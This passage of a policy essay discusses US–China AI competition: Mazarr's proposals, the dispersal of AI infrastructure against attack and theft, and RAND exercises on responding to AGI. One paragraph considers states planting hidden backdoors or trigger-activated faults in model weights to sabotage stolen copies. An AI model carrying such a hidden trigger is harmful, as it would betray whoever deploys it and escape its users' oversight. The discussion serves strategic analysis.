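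Mazarr's alternative to MAIM overlaps with theirs. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-enabled attacks, and hide, disperse and duplicate the parts of its AI industry that an enemy might hit. He thinks this will be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If it comes in a sudden jump instead, defences built for gradual change might not be ready.

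Spreading an AI industry across many sites leaves an attacker with no single target to destroy, but it also makes theft easier, because a spy could steal the weights from any site that holds a copy. A leading state could reduce this problem by keeping its newest model in a few very secure places and dispersing older ones, though an enemy could then disable the newest model more easily.

The leading state might also make stolen copies less trustworthy. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or just claim to have done so, and leave the United States unsure whether it could use them for sensitive work. The leading state could create the same doubt about its own weights by training in a hidden fault that only it knew how to trigger. A rival's generals might then hesitate to rely on a stolen copy in a war. But if the rival found the trigger, it could use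 the fault against the owner.

A government's choice among these options may depend on how much time it thinks it has. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants had to recommend an American response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. Security, verification and stronger defences all take years to build, so a government that waits for a crisis may be left with sabotage and war as the only options it can use quickly.
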